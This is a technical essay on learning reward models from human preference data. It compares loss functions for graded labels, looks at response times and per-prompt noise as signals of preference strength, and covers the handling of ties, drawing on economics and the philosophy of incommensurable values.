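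These methods reduce the spelling fix's advantage but can't remove it. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the fix counts 2.7 times as much as the medical correction. By gain in win rate, it counts 1.8 times as much, since it raises the rate from 50% to 95% and the medical correction raises it from 50% to 75%. With the transformation that Wang and colleagues use, and the uncorrected answers as references, it counts 1.6 times as much. Any score that rises with choice frequency will put 95% ahead of 75%, so a developer needs other information to put the medical correction first.

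### The same problem in happiness surveys

Economists have a similar dispute about comparing average happiness on a scale with no agreed unit. Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, consider surveys that ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". They argue that such surveys can almost never show that one group is happier on average than another without strong assumptions about how happiness varies within each group.

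In their first example, the answers are:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Group B | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Which group has the higher average happiness depends on how the answers are converted to numbers. If the answers count as 2, 1 and 0, the average is 0.65 for Group A and 0.60 for Group B. Suppose instead that happiness follows a normal curve in each group, and that both groups mean the same thing by each answer. Group A has fewer people in the middle category, so its curve must be wider. Since more than half of each group is in the lowest category, widening the curve lowers the average. With the boundaries between the answers at 0 and 1, the average is −0.18 for Group A and −0.14 for Group B.

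A different curve could reverse the result again, and Bond and Lang prove that this is possible for nearly any pair of groups, under mild conditions. Unless the two fitted curves have exactly the same width, they cross somewhere, and stretching one end of the scale far enough reverses the order of the averages. The stretched scale fits the survey equally well. For example, stretching the part below the lowest boundary places unhappy people lower on the scale, but they still answer "not too happy".

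The ranking of two language models by average quality can reverse in the same way. Suppose one model writes slightly better answers to most prompts but gives a few terrible answers that the other avoids. Which model has the higher average depends on how bad those answers are, and the order of the answers doesn't show that.

Bond and Lang report that three well-known findings depend on whether happiness follows a normal curve or a log-normal one, which has a long upper tail. The first is that Moving to Opportunity, an American program that helped poor families move to better neighborhoods, made people happier. The second is that women have become less happy relative to men since the 1970s. The third is the Easterlin paradox, the claim that countries don't become happier as they grow richer.

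One possible reply is to compare medians, because stretching a scale doesn't change who is in the middle. This may be enough for some questions about happiness but wouldn't help with training a language model to maximize an average. Another reply is that people may use rating scales fairly evenly. The economist Andrew Oswald asked people to rate their height on a scale from 0 to 10, and within each sex the answers rose roughly in a straight line with actual height. Bond and Lang object that height has an agreed unit, whereas nobody knows whether the right scale for happiness is more like centimeters or the logarithm of centimeters.

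Researchers could also tie happiness to something with a known unit. Bond and Lang worry that the result would depend on the outcome chosen, and ask why researchers wouldn't simply study that outcome. They cite, for example, strong evidence that Moving to Opportunity reduced symptoms of depression. For a medical chatbot, studying the outcome directly would mean measuring how many patients take the wrong dose instead of inferring it from raters' choices.

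The theorem proves only that some stretching reverses the order, and the amount required might be absurd. Bond and Lang hope that researchers might agree on limits to the stretching that would settle some comparisons. Similar limits could justify some uses of reward scores. If everyone accepted that noise never differs between prompts by more than a factor of two, a score gap 2.7 times as large as another would have to reflect a stronger preference, though not necessarily a more important improvement.

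### What response times can add

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) explains a result already familiar to specialists. If researchers assume nothing about the shape of the noise, choices don't reveal even which of two options has the higher average utility. Choice frequency shows how often the difference in utility is positive, but not how large the positive and negative differences are, which also affects the average.

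In their example, people choose between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20. The utility of an amount z is z^α, where α describes attitude to risk and varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4. People take the sure payment whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. When they prefer the lottery, its utility is up to 2.31 higher than that of the sure payment, but when they don't, it is at most 0.83 lower. The lottery therefore has 0.05 more utility on average, even though people choose it less often.

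This average also depends on the unit chosen for each person's utilities. The formula z^α gives a sure payment of 1 a utility of 1 for every α. If we rescaled each person's utilities so that winning 20 had a utility of 1 instead, nobody's choices would change, but the average would favor the sure payment by about 0.05. Averaging over people requires a common unit for their utilities, just as averaging over prompts requires a common unit for scores.

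Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can replace assumptions about the shape of the noise. They rely on a regularity that psychologists have found in many experiments, which is that people take longer to decide when two options are closer together. Suppose that each decision is faster when the difference in utility felt at that moment is larger. Let p be the share who choose A over B, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A-choosers and B-choosers who have decided by time t. Then A has at least as much average utility as B if, at every time t,

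p × F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_B(t)

In other words, A must never fall behind in the running count of choices. Suppose 100 raters judge the two doses and 75 choose the correct one. If the correct dose leads or ties throughout the count, large differences in favor of the wrong dose are no more common than equally large differences in favor of the correct one, so the average can't favor the wrong dose. But if the wrong dose leads 20 to 15 after ten seconds, the condition fails, and the minority might prefer the wrong dose strongly enough to outweigh the majority's mild preferences.

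If the noise is symmetric, response times can also show which of two preferences is stronger. Suppose 80% of people choose A over B. Then the difference in utility is below zero 20% of the time, and by symmetry it is more than twice its average 20% of the time. These large differences produce the fastest quarter of the choices of A, since 20% is a quarter of 80%. The slowest time in that quarter corresponds to twice the average difference. Researchers can find the corresponding time for another pair, and the pair with the shorter time has the larger average difference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues don't need to assume equal noise for this comparison.

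This is close to what a reward model would need to compare improvements on different prompts. However, the relationship between response time and utility has to be the same for both pairs, which may not hold if a rater needs a minute to read a medical answer and five seconds to read a short one. The method also needs enough judgments of each pair to estimate a distribution of response times, so it can't work with one label per pair.

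Experiments support a link between speed of choice and strength of preference. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, give the example of Anne and Bob, who both choose $40 in two weeks over $25 today. Anne takes five seconds and Bob takes ten, so Anne is probably more patient. The researchers tested this kind of inference against people's choices in longer experiments. In one, 61 people first decided whether to accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Among the 44 who refused, those who refused faster tended to be more averse to losses across all 30 decisions, with a correlation of 0.43. The researchers also compared people who had made the same choice in decisions about risk, delayed payments and sharing money. In these groups of only 19 to 26 people, the correlations between speed and the preferences estimated from the full experiment ranged from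 0.50 to 0.84.

Slow choices were also less stable. When people faced the same gamble twice, first choices that they later reversed took a median of 2.36 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for those they repeated. For choices about delayed payments, the times were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds. A developer with one label per pair could therefore use a slow response as a sign that the same rater might choose differently next time.

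Most of these decisions took one to three seconds and involved a few numbers. Konovalov and Krajbich warn that the results may not extend to slower, more complex decisions, and that complexity, stakes and practice also affect response times. A long pause may mean that someone is indifferent or thinking carefully. A rater who spends two minutes checking a dose and then chooses the correct answer may be surer than one who clicks immediately.

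Even a perfect measure of preference strength would not measure importance. A quick choice also need not mean a strong preference. People are quicker to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are further apart, although they have no preference between them. Raters would probably choose the spelling fix quickly as well as often, because the mistake is easy to see. Adding response times to the choice frequencies could then increase the spelling fix's lead over the medical correction.

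## Training on labels that say how much better

Response times are only a clue to strength of preference, but developers can ask raters about it directly. In a graded comparison, a rater picks the better of two responses and says how much better it is, typically "slightly better", "better" or "much better". A rater who knows pharmacology could call the corrected dose much better than the wrong one, and the corrected spelling only slightly better than the mistake. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't use these grades, so several groups have modified it to include them.

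### Four losses for the same judgment

Suppose a reward model scores the corrected dose one point above the wrong dose, and a rater calls the correction "much better". The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is −log logistic(g), where g is the score gap. Here the loss is 0.31, regardless of how much better the rater said the correction was.

For Llama 2, its 2023 language model, Meta subtracted a margin m from the gap:

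loss = −log logistic(g − m)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta tried margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, the loss on the dose pair is −log logistic(−2), or 2.13, even though the reward model already ranks the two doses correctly. Without a margin, the loss for ranking them the wrong way round by one point is only 1.31.

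At NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the number outside the logarithm:

loss = −m × log logistic(g)

If m is again 3, this scaled loss is 0.94, three times the ordinary loss. The scaling has the same effect as putting three copies of the judgment in the dataset.

Soft labels turn the grade into a probability p that the chosen response is really the better one:

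loss = −p × log logistic(g) − (1 − p) × log logistic(−g)

Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values of p for Meta's four grades. With p at 0.95, the loss on the dose pair is 0.36. The loss is lowest at a gap of 2.94, where the predicted choice frequency is 95%, so minimizing the loss on a single judgment no longer requires an infinite gap.

The fourth method is the ordered logit, which Afsharrad and colleagues take from the statistics of survey answers. It assumes that the rater feels a difference equal to the score gap plus logistic noise. Each grade covers a band of differences, and the rater gives the grade whose band contains the difference felt at that moment. If a band runs from a to b, then

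P(grade) = logistic(b − g) − logistic(a − g)

and the loss is −log P(grade). Training learns the boundaries between bands, called thresholds, together with the scores. Suppose "slightly better" covers differences from 0.5 to 1.5, "better" from 1.5 to 3, and "much better" everything above 3. A gap of 1 then gives "much better" a 12% chance, and the loss is 2.13. This equals the margin loss exactly, because for the top grade the ordered logit is a margin loss with a learned margin.

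The two differ on lower grades. The table shows the loss at a gap of 1 for ratings of "much better" and "slightly better". It also shows the correction, which is how fast the loss falls as the gap widens.

| Method | "Much better": loss | Correction | "Slightly better": loss | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
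| Soft label | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Ordered logit | 2.13 | 0.88 | 1.41 | 0.00 |

When the label is "slightly better", the ordered logit does not change a gap of 1, because 1 is the middle of that band. It would narrow a gap of 2, while the margin and scaled losses would keep widening it.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues worry that a loss as high as 2.13 on a correct ranking could lead training away from that ranking. The correction widens the gap between this pair's scores, so it can't reverse their order, but it could harm the rankings of other pairs because the same parameters score them all.

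### What "much better" means in each loss

Each formula rests on a different assumption about what a rater means by "much better". In the margin loss, it means a gap of about three points or more. With soft labels, it is in effect a forecast that 95% of judgments would agree. In the scaled loss, it counts as three votes. Grades affect the best gap under the scaled loss only if they differ across judgments. If every label changed from "slightly better" to "much better", every term would triple and the best gap would stay the same.

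The spelling and dose corrections show how much this matters. Suppose again that the corrected spelling wins 95% of the time and the corrected dose 75%, because half the raters know the right dose and half guess. Those who know the dose call it "much better", and every other judgment is "slightly better". With plenty of judgments and the numbers above, each loss is lowest at these gaps:

| Method | Spelling gap | Dose gap |
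|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 2.94 | 1.10 |
| Scaled | 2.94 | 1.95 |
| Margin | 3.90 | 3.22 |
| Soft label | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Ordered logit | 0.92 | 2.15 |

Every method reduces the spelling fix's relative advantage, but only the ordered logit puts the dose ahead. It treats "slightly better" as also setting an upper limit on the gap, so near-unanimous slight preferences don't add up to a large gap. This assumes that raters grade by how much better the response is. If they said "much better" whenever a mistake was easy to see, none of the four losses would help.

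The result also depends on the numbers assigned to the grades. Raising the margin for "much better" from 3 to 5 would give the dose a gap of about 5.0 and put it ahead of the spelling, but the raters' judgments give no reason to choose 5 over 3.

Spacing the labels equally doesn't settle which numbers to use, because steps that are equal on one scale can be unequal on another. Margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 are equally spaced in score. Soft labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 are equally spaced in choice frequency, but they correspond to score gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, so the top step is two and a half times as large as the bottom one. The raters' words give only an order, as "very happy" and "pretty happy" do in a happiness survey.

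Learning the thresholds allows their spacing to be estimated from the data, but only under the assumption that noise is logistic and equally large on every prompt. Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that if a reward model can place every training pair in the right band, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. To limit the scale, they add a penalty on the squared thresholds, so the size of the scores depends partly on the penalty's weight.

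### How much grades improve reward models

*HelpSteer2-Preference* was the first to carefully compare the ordinary, margin and scaled losses on the same data. Three to five raters judged each pair of responses on a six-step scale with no option for a tie, although they could reject both responses as invalid. For each pair, the researchers kept the three most similar judgments, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which these three judgments were more than two points apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

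They trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model gets credit for scoring the better one higher. The ordinary and margin losses both reached 91.5%, and the scaled loss reached 92.7%. When the researchers started from a model already trained on separate helpfulness ratings, the ordinary, margin and scaled losses reached 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%, respectively. A model trained on those ratings alone reached 93.0%, so graded comparisons were not obviously better than ratings.

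The advantage nearly disappeared when Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained chatbots with DPO versions of the three losses. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts graded by an AI judge, the chatbots scored 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%, with uncertainty of about three points either way.

According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin term for Llama 3 because the improvement from it shrank as the dataset grew. This is consistent with grades helping a reward model mainly when data is scarce. With enough judgments of similar pairs, how often people choose each response supplies much of the same information.

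Afsharrad and colleagues tested the ordered logit against the margin, scaled and soft-label losses on three language models with seven to eight billion parameters. They used HelpSteer2 and its larger successor, HelpSteer3, and scored each reward model on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. The ordered logit with symmetric thresholds had the highest average in seven of the twelve resulting comparisons, and one of the three older losses did in four. The largest lead was on RewardBench, where Llama trained on HelpSteer2 reached 84.3% with the ordered logit and 80.2% with the margin loss. All the runs used the same random seed, and gaps of a point or two could easily come from chance.

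The ordered logit can also predict grades. On HelpSteer3's validation data, it predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time and came within one grade about 85% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set of 448 pairs, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. For comparison, the researchers fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the other losses, and the best came within one grade 48.7% of the time.

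A simpler baseline is to predict "about equal" for every pair. In the HelpSteer2 data, 22% of pairs have an average grade of zero and another 33% are one step away, so this baseline would be within one grade about 55% of the time. The ordered logit was within one grade 72.5% of the time, so it clearly learned something about strength. The reward models with thresholds added afterwards did worse than the baseline.

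Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the ordered logit makes smaller mistakes than ordinary Bradley-Terry training. When it ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the worse response 0.50 points higher on average, compared with 3.83 for Bradley-Terry. But the penalty on thresholds also keeps all of the ordered logit's scores small. Dividing every Bradley-Terry score by eight would shrink its mistakes by about as much without changing any rankings. The drop in the number of mistakes, from 433 to 282, is better evidence because it does not depend on the scale of the scores.

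### When noise differs between prompts

If judging tax answers is noisier than judging sleep answers, the same grade could describe different gaps. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each prompt its own noise level q, so that

P(A over B) = logistic((r(A) − r(B)) / q)

They then combine q with a margin in two ways:

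loss 1 = −log logistic(g / q − m)

loss 2 = −log logistic((g − m) / q)

On a prompt with q at 2 and a margin of 3, the first loss requires a gap of 6 and the second a gap of 3. Under the first, "much better" means clearly better given how hard the responses are to judge, while under the second it means better by a fixed amount on every prompt. Only the second meaning would let a developer trade improvements on different prompts against each other, but the grades don't show which meaning raters have in mind.

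The data are also too limited to estimate q for each prompt separately. Khorasani and colleagues prove that even if we knew the exact quantity inside the logistic function in the second loss, we could determine q only if no set of scores for the responses to a prompt has differences equal to the margins. For example, suppose A is slightly better than B, B is slightly better than C, and A is slightly better than C, each with a margin of 1. No three scores have all these differences, so the condition holds. Excluding pairs that compare a response with itself, the condition holds for none of the 6,765 prompts in the HelpSteer2 training data and for 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3.

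Khorasani and colleagues therefore train one small network to predict q from features of the prompt, with q limited to values between one half and two. They fit the network to the errors of five auxiliary language models, each tested on prompts it had not trained on. They acknowledge that q may reflect those models' errors instead of raters' noise. They also prove that differences in how much response length varies can alone produce different values of q, so their main method divides each response's DPO score by its length.

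With Llama 3.1 8B and 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, this method beat ordinary DPO 65.3% of the time, as judged by a separate reward model. With q fixed at 1 for all prompts, it won 56.6% of the time. Learning q made much less difference without the length adjustment. The second loss won 55.8% of the time, compared with 54.8% for a plain fixed margin. The gain from learning q with length adjustment is large, though it comes from only one training run per method. It remains unclear whether q measures noise in human judgment.

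### Comparing one preference with another

Developers can avoid assigning numbers to grades by asking which of two preferences is stronger. The preferences can come from different prompts, as with the dose correction and the spelling fix.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, use the weaker preference's gap as the margin for the stronger one:

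loss = −log logistic(g of the stronger preference − g of the weaker preference)

They hold the weaker gap fixed during each update, because otherwise training could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. They argue that people find such comparisons easier than numerical scales, but they used no human raters. They derived some labels from differences between scores that AI models gave to responses, and got others by asking GPT-4.1-mini.

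With labels from the AI scores, they trained Llama 3.2 3B to 78.9% on RewardBench, compared with 77.5% for DPO with the true score difference as its margin and 75.5% for ordinary DPO. With labels from GPT-4.1-mini on 5,000 preferences, every method scored between 73.1% and 73.8%. Another reward model still rated their model's answers above ordinary DPO's 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for DPO with score-based margins.

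These results came from pairing preferences at random, which also changes how often each preference counts, because only the stronger preference in a pair affects the update. A preference stronger than 90% of the others counts in 90% of its pairings, while one stronger than only 10% counts in 10%, so the first has nine times as much influence. Chittepu and colleagues liken this to the scaled loss. When they gave every preference equal representation instead, accuracy on test data from the same source rose from 71% to 80%, but the quality of the generated answers fell. Much of the improvement in answers may therefore come from ignoring weak preferences.

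*ResponseRank* can use any signal of preference strength. It uses the signal to rank the comparisons in each group, such as one rater's judgments, from strongest to weakest, and adds an anchor with a fixed score of zero at the bottom. The loss is the negative log probability of drawing the items in that order when the chance of drawing each next item is proportional to exp(g), where g is the item's score.

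Suppose the dose correction has a gap of 1 and the spelling fix a gap of 2, but the signal ranks the dose correction as stronger. The loss is

−log(e¹ / (e¹ + e² + 1)) − log(e² / (e² + 1)) = 1.53

If the signal had ranked the spelling fix as stronger, the loss would be 0.72. Training on the first ranking widens the dose gap and narrows the spelling gap. For a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so a developer can include judgments that have no strength signal.

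The method worked in simulations that generated response times from known true utilities. It matched Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the response times made it perform worse, which shows that they carried useful information.

The test on human data used MultiPref, a dataset with 5,323 prompts and 227 crowdworkers in which four raters judged each pair. Each rater also said whether the preference was slight or clear. The researchers compared this stated strength, response time, and agreement among the four raters as signals of how strong a preference was, and used a random ranking of comparisons as a control. They repeated every experiment with 30 random seeds and tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark with different prompts.

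Training on agreement raised the benchmark score by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, and matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Training on stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Response time did poorly, even though the researchers compared times only within one rater's judgments and between texts of similar length. But MultiPref raters also filled in their reasons and several other ratings, so the recorded times included much more than the choice. The result is therefore weak evidence about datasets in which raters only click.

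The 30% saving is in the number of pairs. Measuring agreement takes several judgments per pair, so a developer who usually buys one per pair would pay 2.8 times as much for four judgments on 70% of the pairs. If a dataset already has several raters per pair, measuring agreement adds no labeling cost.

Agreement is also an odd measure of strength, because it is choice frequency estimated from four judgments. All four raters would choose the corrected spelling about 81% of the time and the corrected dose about 32% of the time, so agreement would usually rank the spelling fix as the stronger preference. With this signal, ResponseRank recovers what the Bradley-Terry model would learn from repeated judgments, and likewise fails to separate strength from noise.

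### Measuring strength or removing errors

A stronger grade can help training because it may show that the gap between the responses is large, or that the label is probably right. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues use the second reason to explain the scaled loss. Raters make more errors when the difference is slight, so giving slight preferences less weight makes training less sensitive to those errors.

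Their own experiments support this explanation, since cleaning the data helped at least as much as using the grades. When training started from the model trained on helpfulness ratings, the scaled loss beat the ordinary loss by 1.0 point on RewardBench. Removing the pairs on which raters disagreed widely also added 1.0 point, and dropping each pair's outlying judgments added another 0.4.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result without asking raters for grades. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each with the examples in a different order, and used the average score gap between the chosen and rejected responses as the strength of each preference. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning the models favored the response the rater had rejected.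 On validation data, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest estimated strength, 54% of those near zero and 16% of the 500 lowest.

They then used the estimated strength as a margin. With the margin alone, accuracy on the original validation data rose and then declined as the reward model began to fit mistaken labels. Reversing or softening the labels whose estimated strength was negative gave steadier results and made training a language model against these reward models more stable.

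Grades predict whether another rater will agree, as they should if they track reliability. Khorasani and colleagues set aside one rater's judgment on HelpSteer3 pairs where all the other raters agreed. That rater agreed with the others 96.4% of the time when their average grade was close to "slightly better", and 100% of the time when it was higher. Filtering could explain the 100% figure. If HelpSteer3 dropped pairs with judgments more than two points apart, as HelpSteer2-Preference does, a rater could never oppose a majority with a higher average grade. Even without such a filter, Khorasani and colleagues note, the pattern could reflect either a large gap between the responses or low noise.

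Afsharrad and colleagues moved every HelpSteer2 training label one grade up or down at random. The ordered logit model trained on these labels scored 84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Replacing half the labels with random ones, which often reversed the winner, cut the score to 75.7%. They suggest that learned thresholds absorb the one-grade shifts, but thresholds can't correct shifts that go up and down at random. A simpler explanation is that moving a label by one grade never turns a win into a loss, and RewardBench tests only which response scores higher.

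Nearly all of the evidence for graded training comes from benchmarks that test only whether the order is right, so it can't show whether the gaps have the right size. Better gaps could still improve the order, as ResponseRank points out. If a rater strongly prefers A to C and only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C, even if nobody compared them. The simulations show this can work when the signal is good. On human judgments, however, stated strength added little to the benchmark score and agreement added much more, so most of the gain so far probably comes from giving unreliable labels less weight.

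To separate the two explanations, a developer would need pairs with high agreement but low grades, and pairs with the reverse. For example, everyone might slightly prefer a spelling fix, while only informed raters strongly prefer a dose correction. The developer could train one reward model on the grades and another on agreement, then ask informed people which correction they would rather have. None of these experiments included that test.

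## Ties, indifference and options that cannot be ranked

Raters often find neither response better, and preference datasets handle these cases badly. Some, like HelpSteer2, offer raters no tie option and then leave out the closest pairs. Developers who offer a tie button usually assume it means the two responses are equally good. But raters may press it for other reasons, and some of those reasons don't justify equal scores.

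### Four reasons to press one button

Suppose a user writes that their father has died and asks what they need to do. If two responses list the same steps in almost the same words, a rater may see no difference between them. If one list has a slightly clearer heading, the rater may notice it but think the difference too small to matter. If both lists give the wrong deadline for registering the death, the rater may press the tie button to reject both. If one response is kind but vague about the paperwork and the other is thorough but cold, the rater may see the differences clearly but be unable to weigh kindness against thoroughness.

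Nearly equal scores are right for the two similar lists. They may also be right for the two lists with the wrong deadline, although the record then doesn't show that both are bad. Equal scores may be a mistake for the kind response and the thorough one.

Christiano and colleagues separated some of these cases by giving raters one answer for "equally good" and another for pairs they couldn't compare. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used separate buttons for "Both Good" and "Both Bad". More than 1,900 listeners made over 120,000 comparisons of computer-generated speech in ten Indian languages, first overall and then on six qualities such as intelligibility. To predict the overall choice from the six qualities, the researchers reduced the four possible answers to two, coding "both good" as a preference for recording A and "both bad" as a preference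 for B. The predictions were 86% accurate on languages left out of training, but this coding confuses how good the recordings are with which one is better.

### Luce's 401 cups of coffee

Luce (1956) argued in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* that people can't discriminate finely enough for indifference to work like exact equality. If A is exactly as good as B, and B is exactly as good as C, then A is exactly as good as C. Economists had generally assumed that the same holds for indifference.

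*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes a counterexample to the assumption that indifference is transitive. A person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is given 401 cups. The first contains one cube, and each cup after it contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The person will be indifferent between any cup and the next, but not between the first and the last.

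Luce called this pattern of preferences a semiorder. Someone with such preferences chooses x over y only when

u(x) > u(y) + δ

where u is utility and δ is a fixed threshold, a version of the just noticeable difference without any probabilities. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that, for a finite set of options, this rule is equivalent to a few conditions on the preferences themselves. According to one of them, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, then any fourth option must be noticeably worse than A or noticeably better than C. The reason is that A and C are more than two thresholds apart, so nothing can lie within one threshold of both.

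A developer who compares each new version of a chatbot only with the previous one could have the same problem as the coffee drinker. Raters might call every update a tie while the answers slowly became much worse.

### Does a small improvement break the tie?

Philosophers have a test for whether two options that seem tied are really equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Ruth Chang named this the small improvement argument. Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

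The test works on chatbot responses too. Suppose a rater can't choose between the kind response and the thorough one. The developer adds the registry office's phone number to the thorough response, and the rater prefers the new version to the old. If the rater still can't choose between the new version and the kind response, the original two weren't exactly equal, because improving one of two equal responses should make it the preferred one.

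But this result doesn't prove that the responses are incomparable, because a semiorder also allows it. Suppose a coffee drinker always prefers less sugar but notices only differences of more than half a cube. Cups with 2.5 and 2.2 cubes are tied. Reducing the 2.5 to 1.9 is a noticeable improvement, but the new cup still ties with the one at 2.2. A second noticeable improvement, to 1.3, breaks the tie. The condition about fourth options guarantees this in any semiorder. A developer should therefore make two successive improvements to one response, each large enough for the rater to notice. If the responses are still tied after both, no single scale with a fixed threshold can explain the tie.

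Real judgments also contain noise. Suppose the kind and thorough responses each win half the time against each other, and the version with the phone number beats the original thorough response 90% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that it will also beat the kind response 90% of the time. If it wins only 55%, the model is wrong, but the rater may still have a single scale, because Thurstone's correlation term could also explain the result. Impressions of two nearly identical responses rise and fall together, so a small improvement is obvious between them but harder to notice in a comparison with something very different. A group split over kindness, like the one split over oysters, could also produce the 55%, so the developer would need repeated judgments from the same people to rule that out.

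Philosophers disagree about what it means when a tie survives a small improvement to one option. Some think one option is better but we don't know which. Others think "better" is vague, like "bald", and has borderline cases. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that this test can't distinguish such vagueness from true incomparability.

Chang thinks some of these options are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She considers a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to the last sculptor, and Chang argues that the difference between neighbors is too small for Mozart to be comparable to one but not the other. So Mozart must be comparable to Michelangelo. Luce's coffee example is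 a reason to be careful with this argument, since no single step seems to make a difference there either.

Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that two options are on a par when it is rational to prefer either one. On this account, raters who disagree over whether the kind response or the thorough one is better may both be right, even though a reward model would treat their disagreement as noise.

### Two ways to add ties to Bradley-Terry

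Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two classic models. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed theirs in 1967 because some judges' perception isn't sharp enough to detect a small difference. Their model is an ordered logit with three grades, in which the rater declares a tie if the felt difference lies between −α and α. If g is the score gap, then

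P(A wins) = logistic(g − α)

P(B wins) = logistic(−g − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

With a threshold α of 0.5 and a gap of 1, A wins 62% of the time, B wins 18%, and 20% of judgments are ties. Even with a gap of zero, only 24% are ties, because noise often pushes the felt difference past the threshold.

The model can fit Luce's coffee example if someone compares the first and last cups. Suppose a rater calls all 400 neighboring pairs ties but prefers the first cup to the last. Scoring those two cups four points apart requires a gap of only 0.01 between neighbors. Compared with giving every cup the same score, this adds about 0.01 to the total loss on the ties and removes 0.94 from the loss on the one clear choice. Without that choice, the best fit would give all 401 cups the same score.

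Roger Davidson's model of 1970 has a different motive. He wanted to keep Luce's choice axiom, so that adding a tie button would not change the odds of A against B. He also wanted the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. If v is the exponential of a response's score, the chances of the three outcomes are in the proportions

A wins : B wins : tie = v(A) : v(B) : δ × √(v(A) × v(B))

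Here δ sets how common ties are. With δ at 0.65, equally good responses tie 24% of the time, as in the Rao-Kupper example. At a gap of 1, A wins 57% of the time, B wins 21%, and 22% are ties. A's wins outnumber B's by 2.7 to 1, the same ratio as without a tie button. In the Rao-Kupper model, adding the button raises the ratio to 3.4 to 1, because ties replace a larger share of B's wins than of A's.

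### Dropping ties, splitting them or forcing a choice

Many developers still fit the plain Bradley-Terry model, so they have to decide how to handle ties. The table shows the gap the model would learn from plenty of judgments when the true gap is 1 and ties are as common as in the examples above.

| Treatment of ties | Rao-Kupper raters | Davidson raters |
|---|---|---|
| Developer drops them | 1.23 | 1.00 |
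| Developer counts each as half a win for both | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Raters must choose, and pick at random | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Raters must choose, and follow the model without a tie button | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove that forcing a choice shrinks the learned gap when raters follow the Rao-Kupper model. The shrinkage is modest in the table but grows with the threshold. At the threshold of 1.61 used in their experiments, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.58. Their proof assumes that raters who would have declared a tie choose at random. If those raters instead follow whatever slight difference they feel, forcing a choice doesn't shrink the gap.

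Dropping ties is harmless in Davidson's model if the other judgments of the same pair remain. But with only one judgment per pair, dropping a tie removes the pair and the evidence that the two responses are close.

Half-wins are also better than they look in the table. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) note in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* that Davidson's model needs only the total number of ties and, for each item, its wins plus half its ties. Splitting ties into half-wins therefore loses nothing if the developer then fits Davidson's model. The gap shrinks to 0.75 because the plain Bradley-Terry model treats half-wins as real disagreement.

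### Training on tied pairs

In 2024, developers commonly removed close pairs before DPO training. Chen and colleagues report that Meta did so for Llama 3, and that the developers of Qwen2 kept only the most and least preferred of several responses. Chen and colleagues instead replaced the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula, so that a tie pulls the gap between the two responses' scores toward zero.

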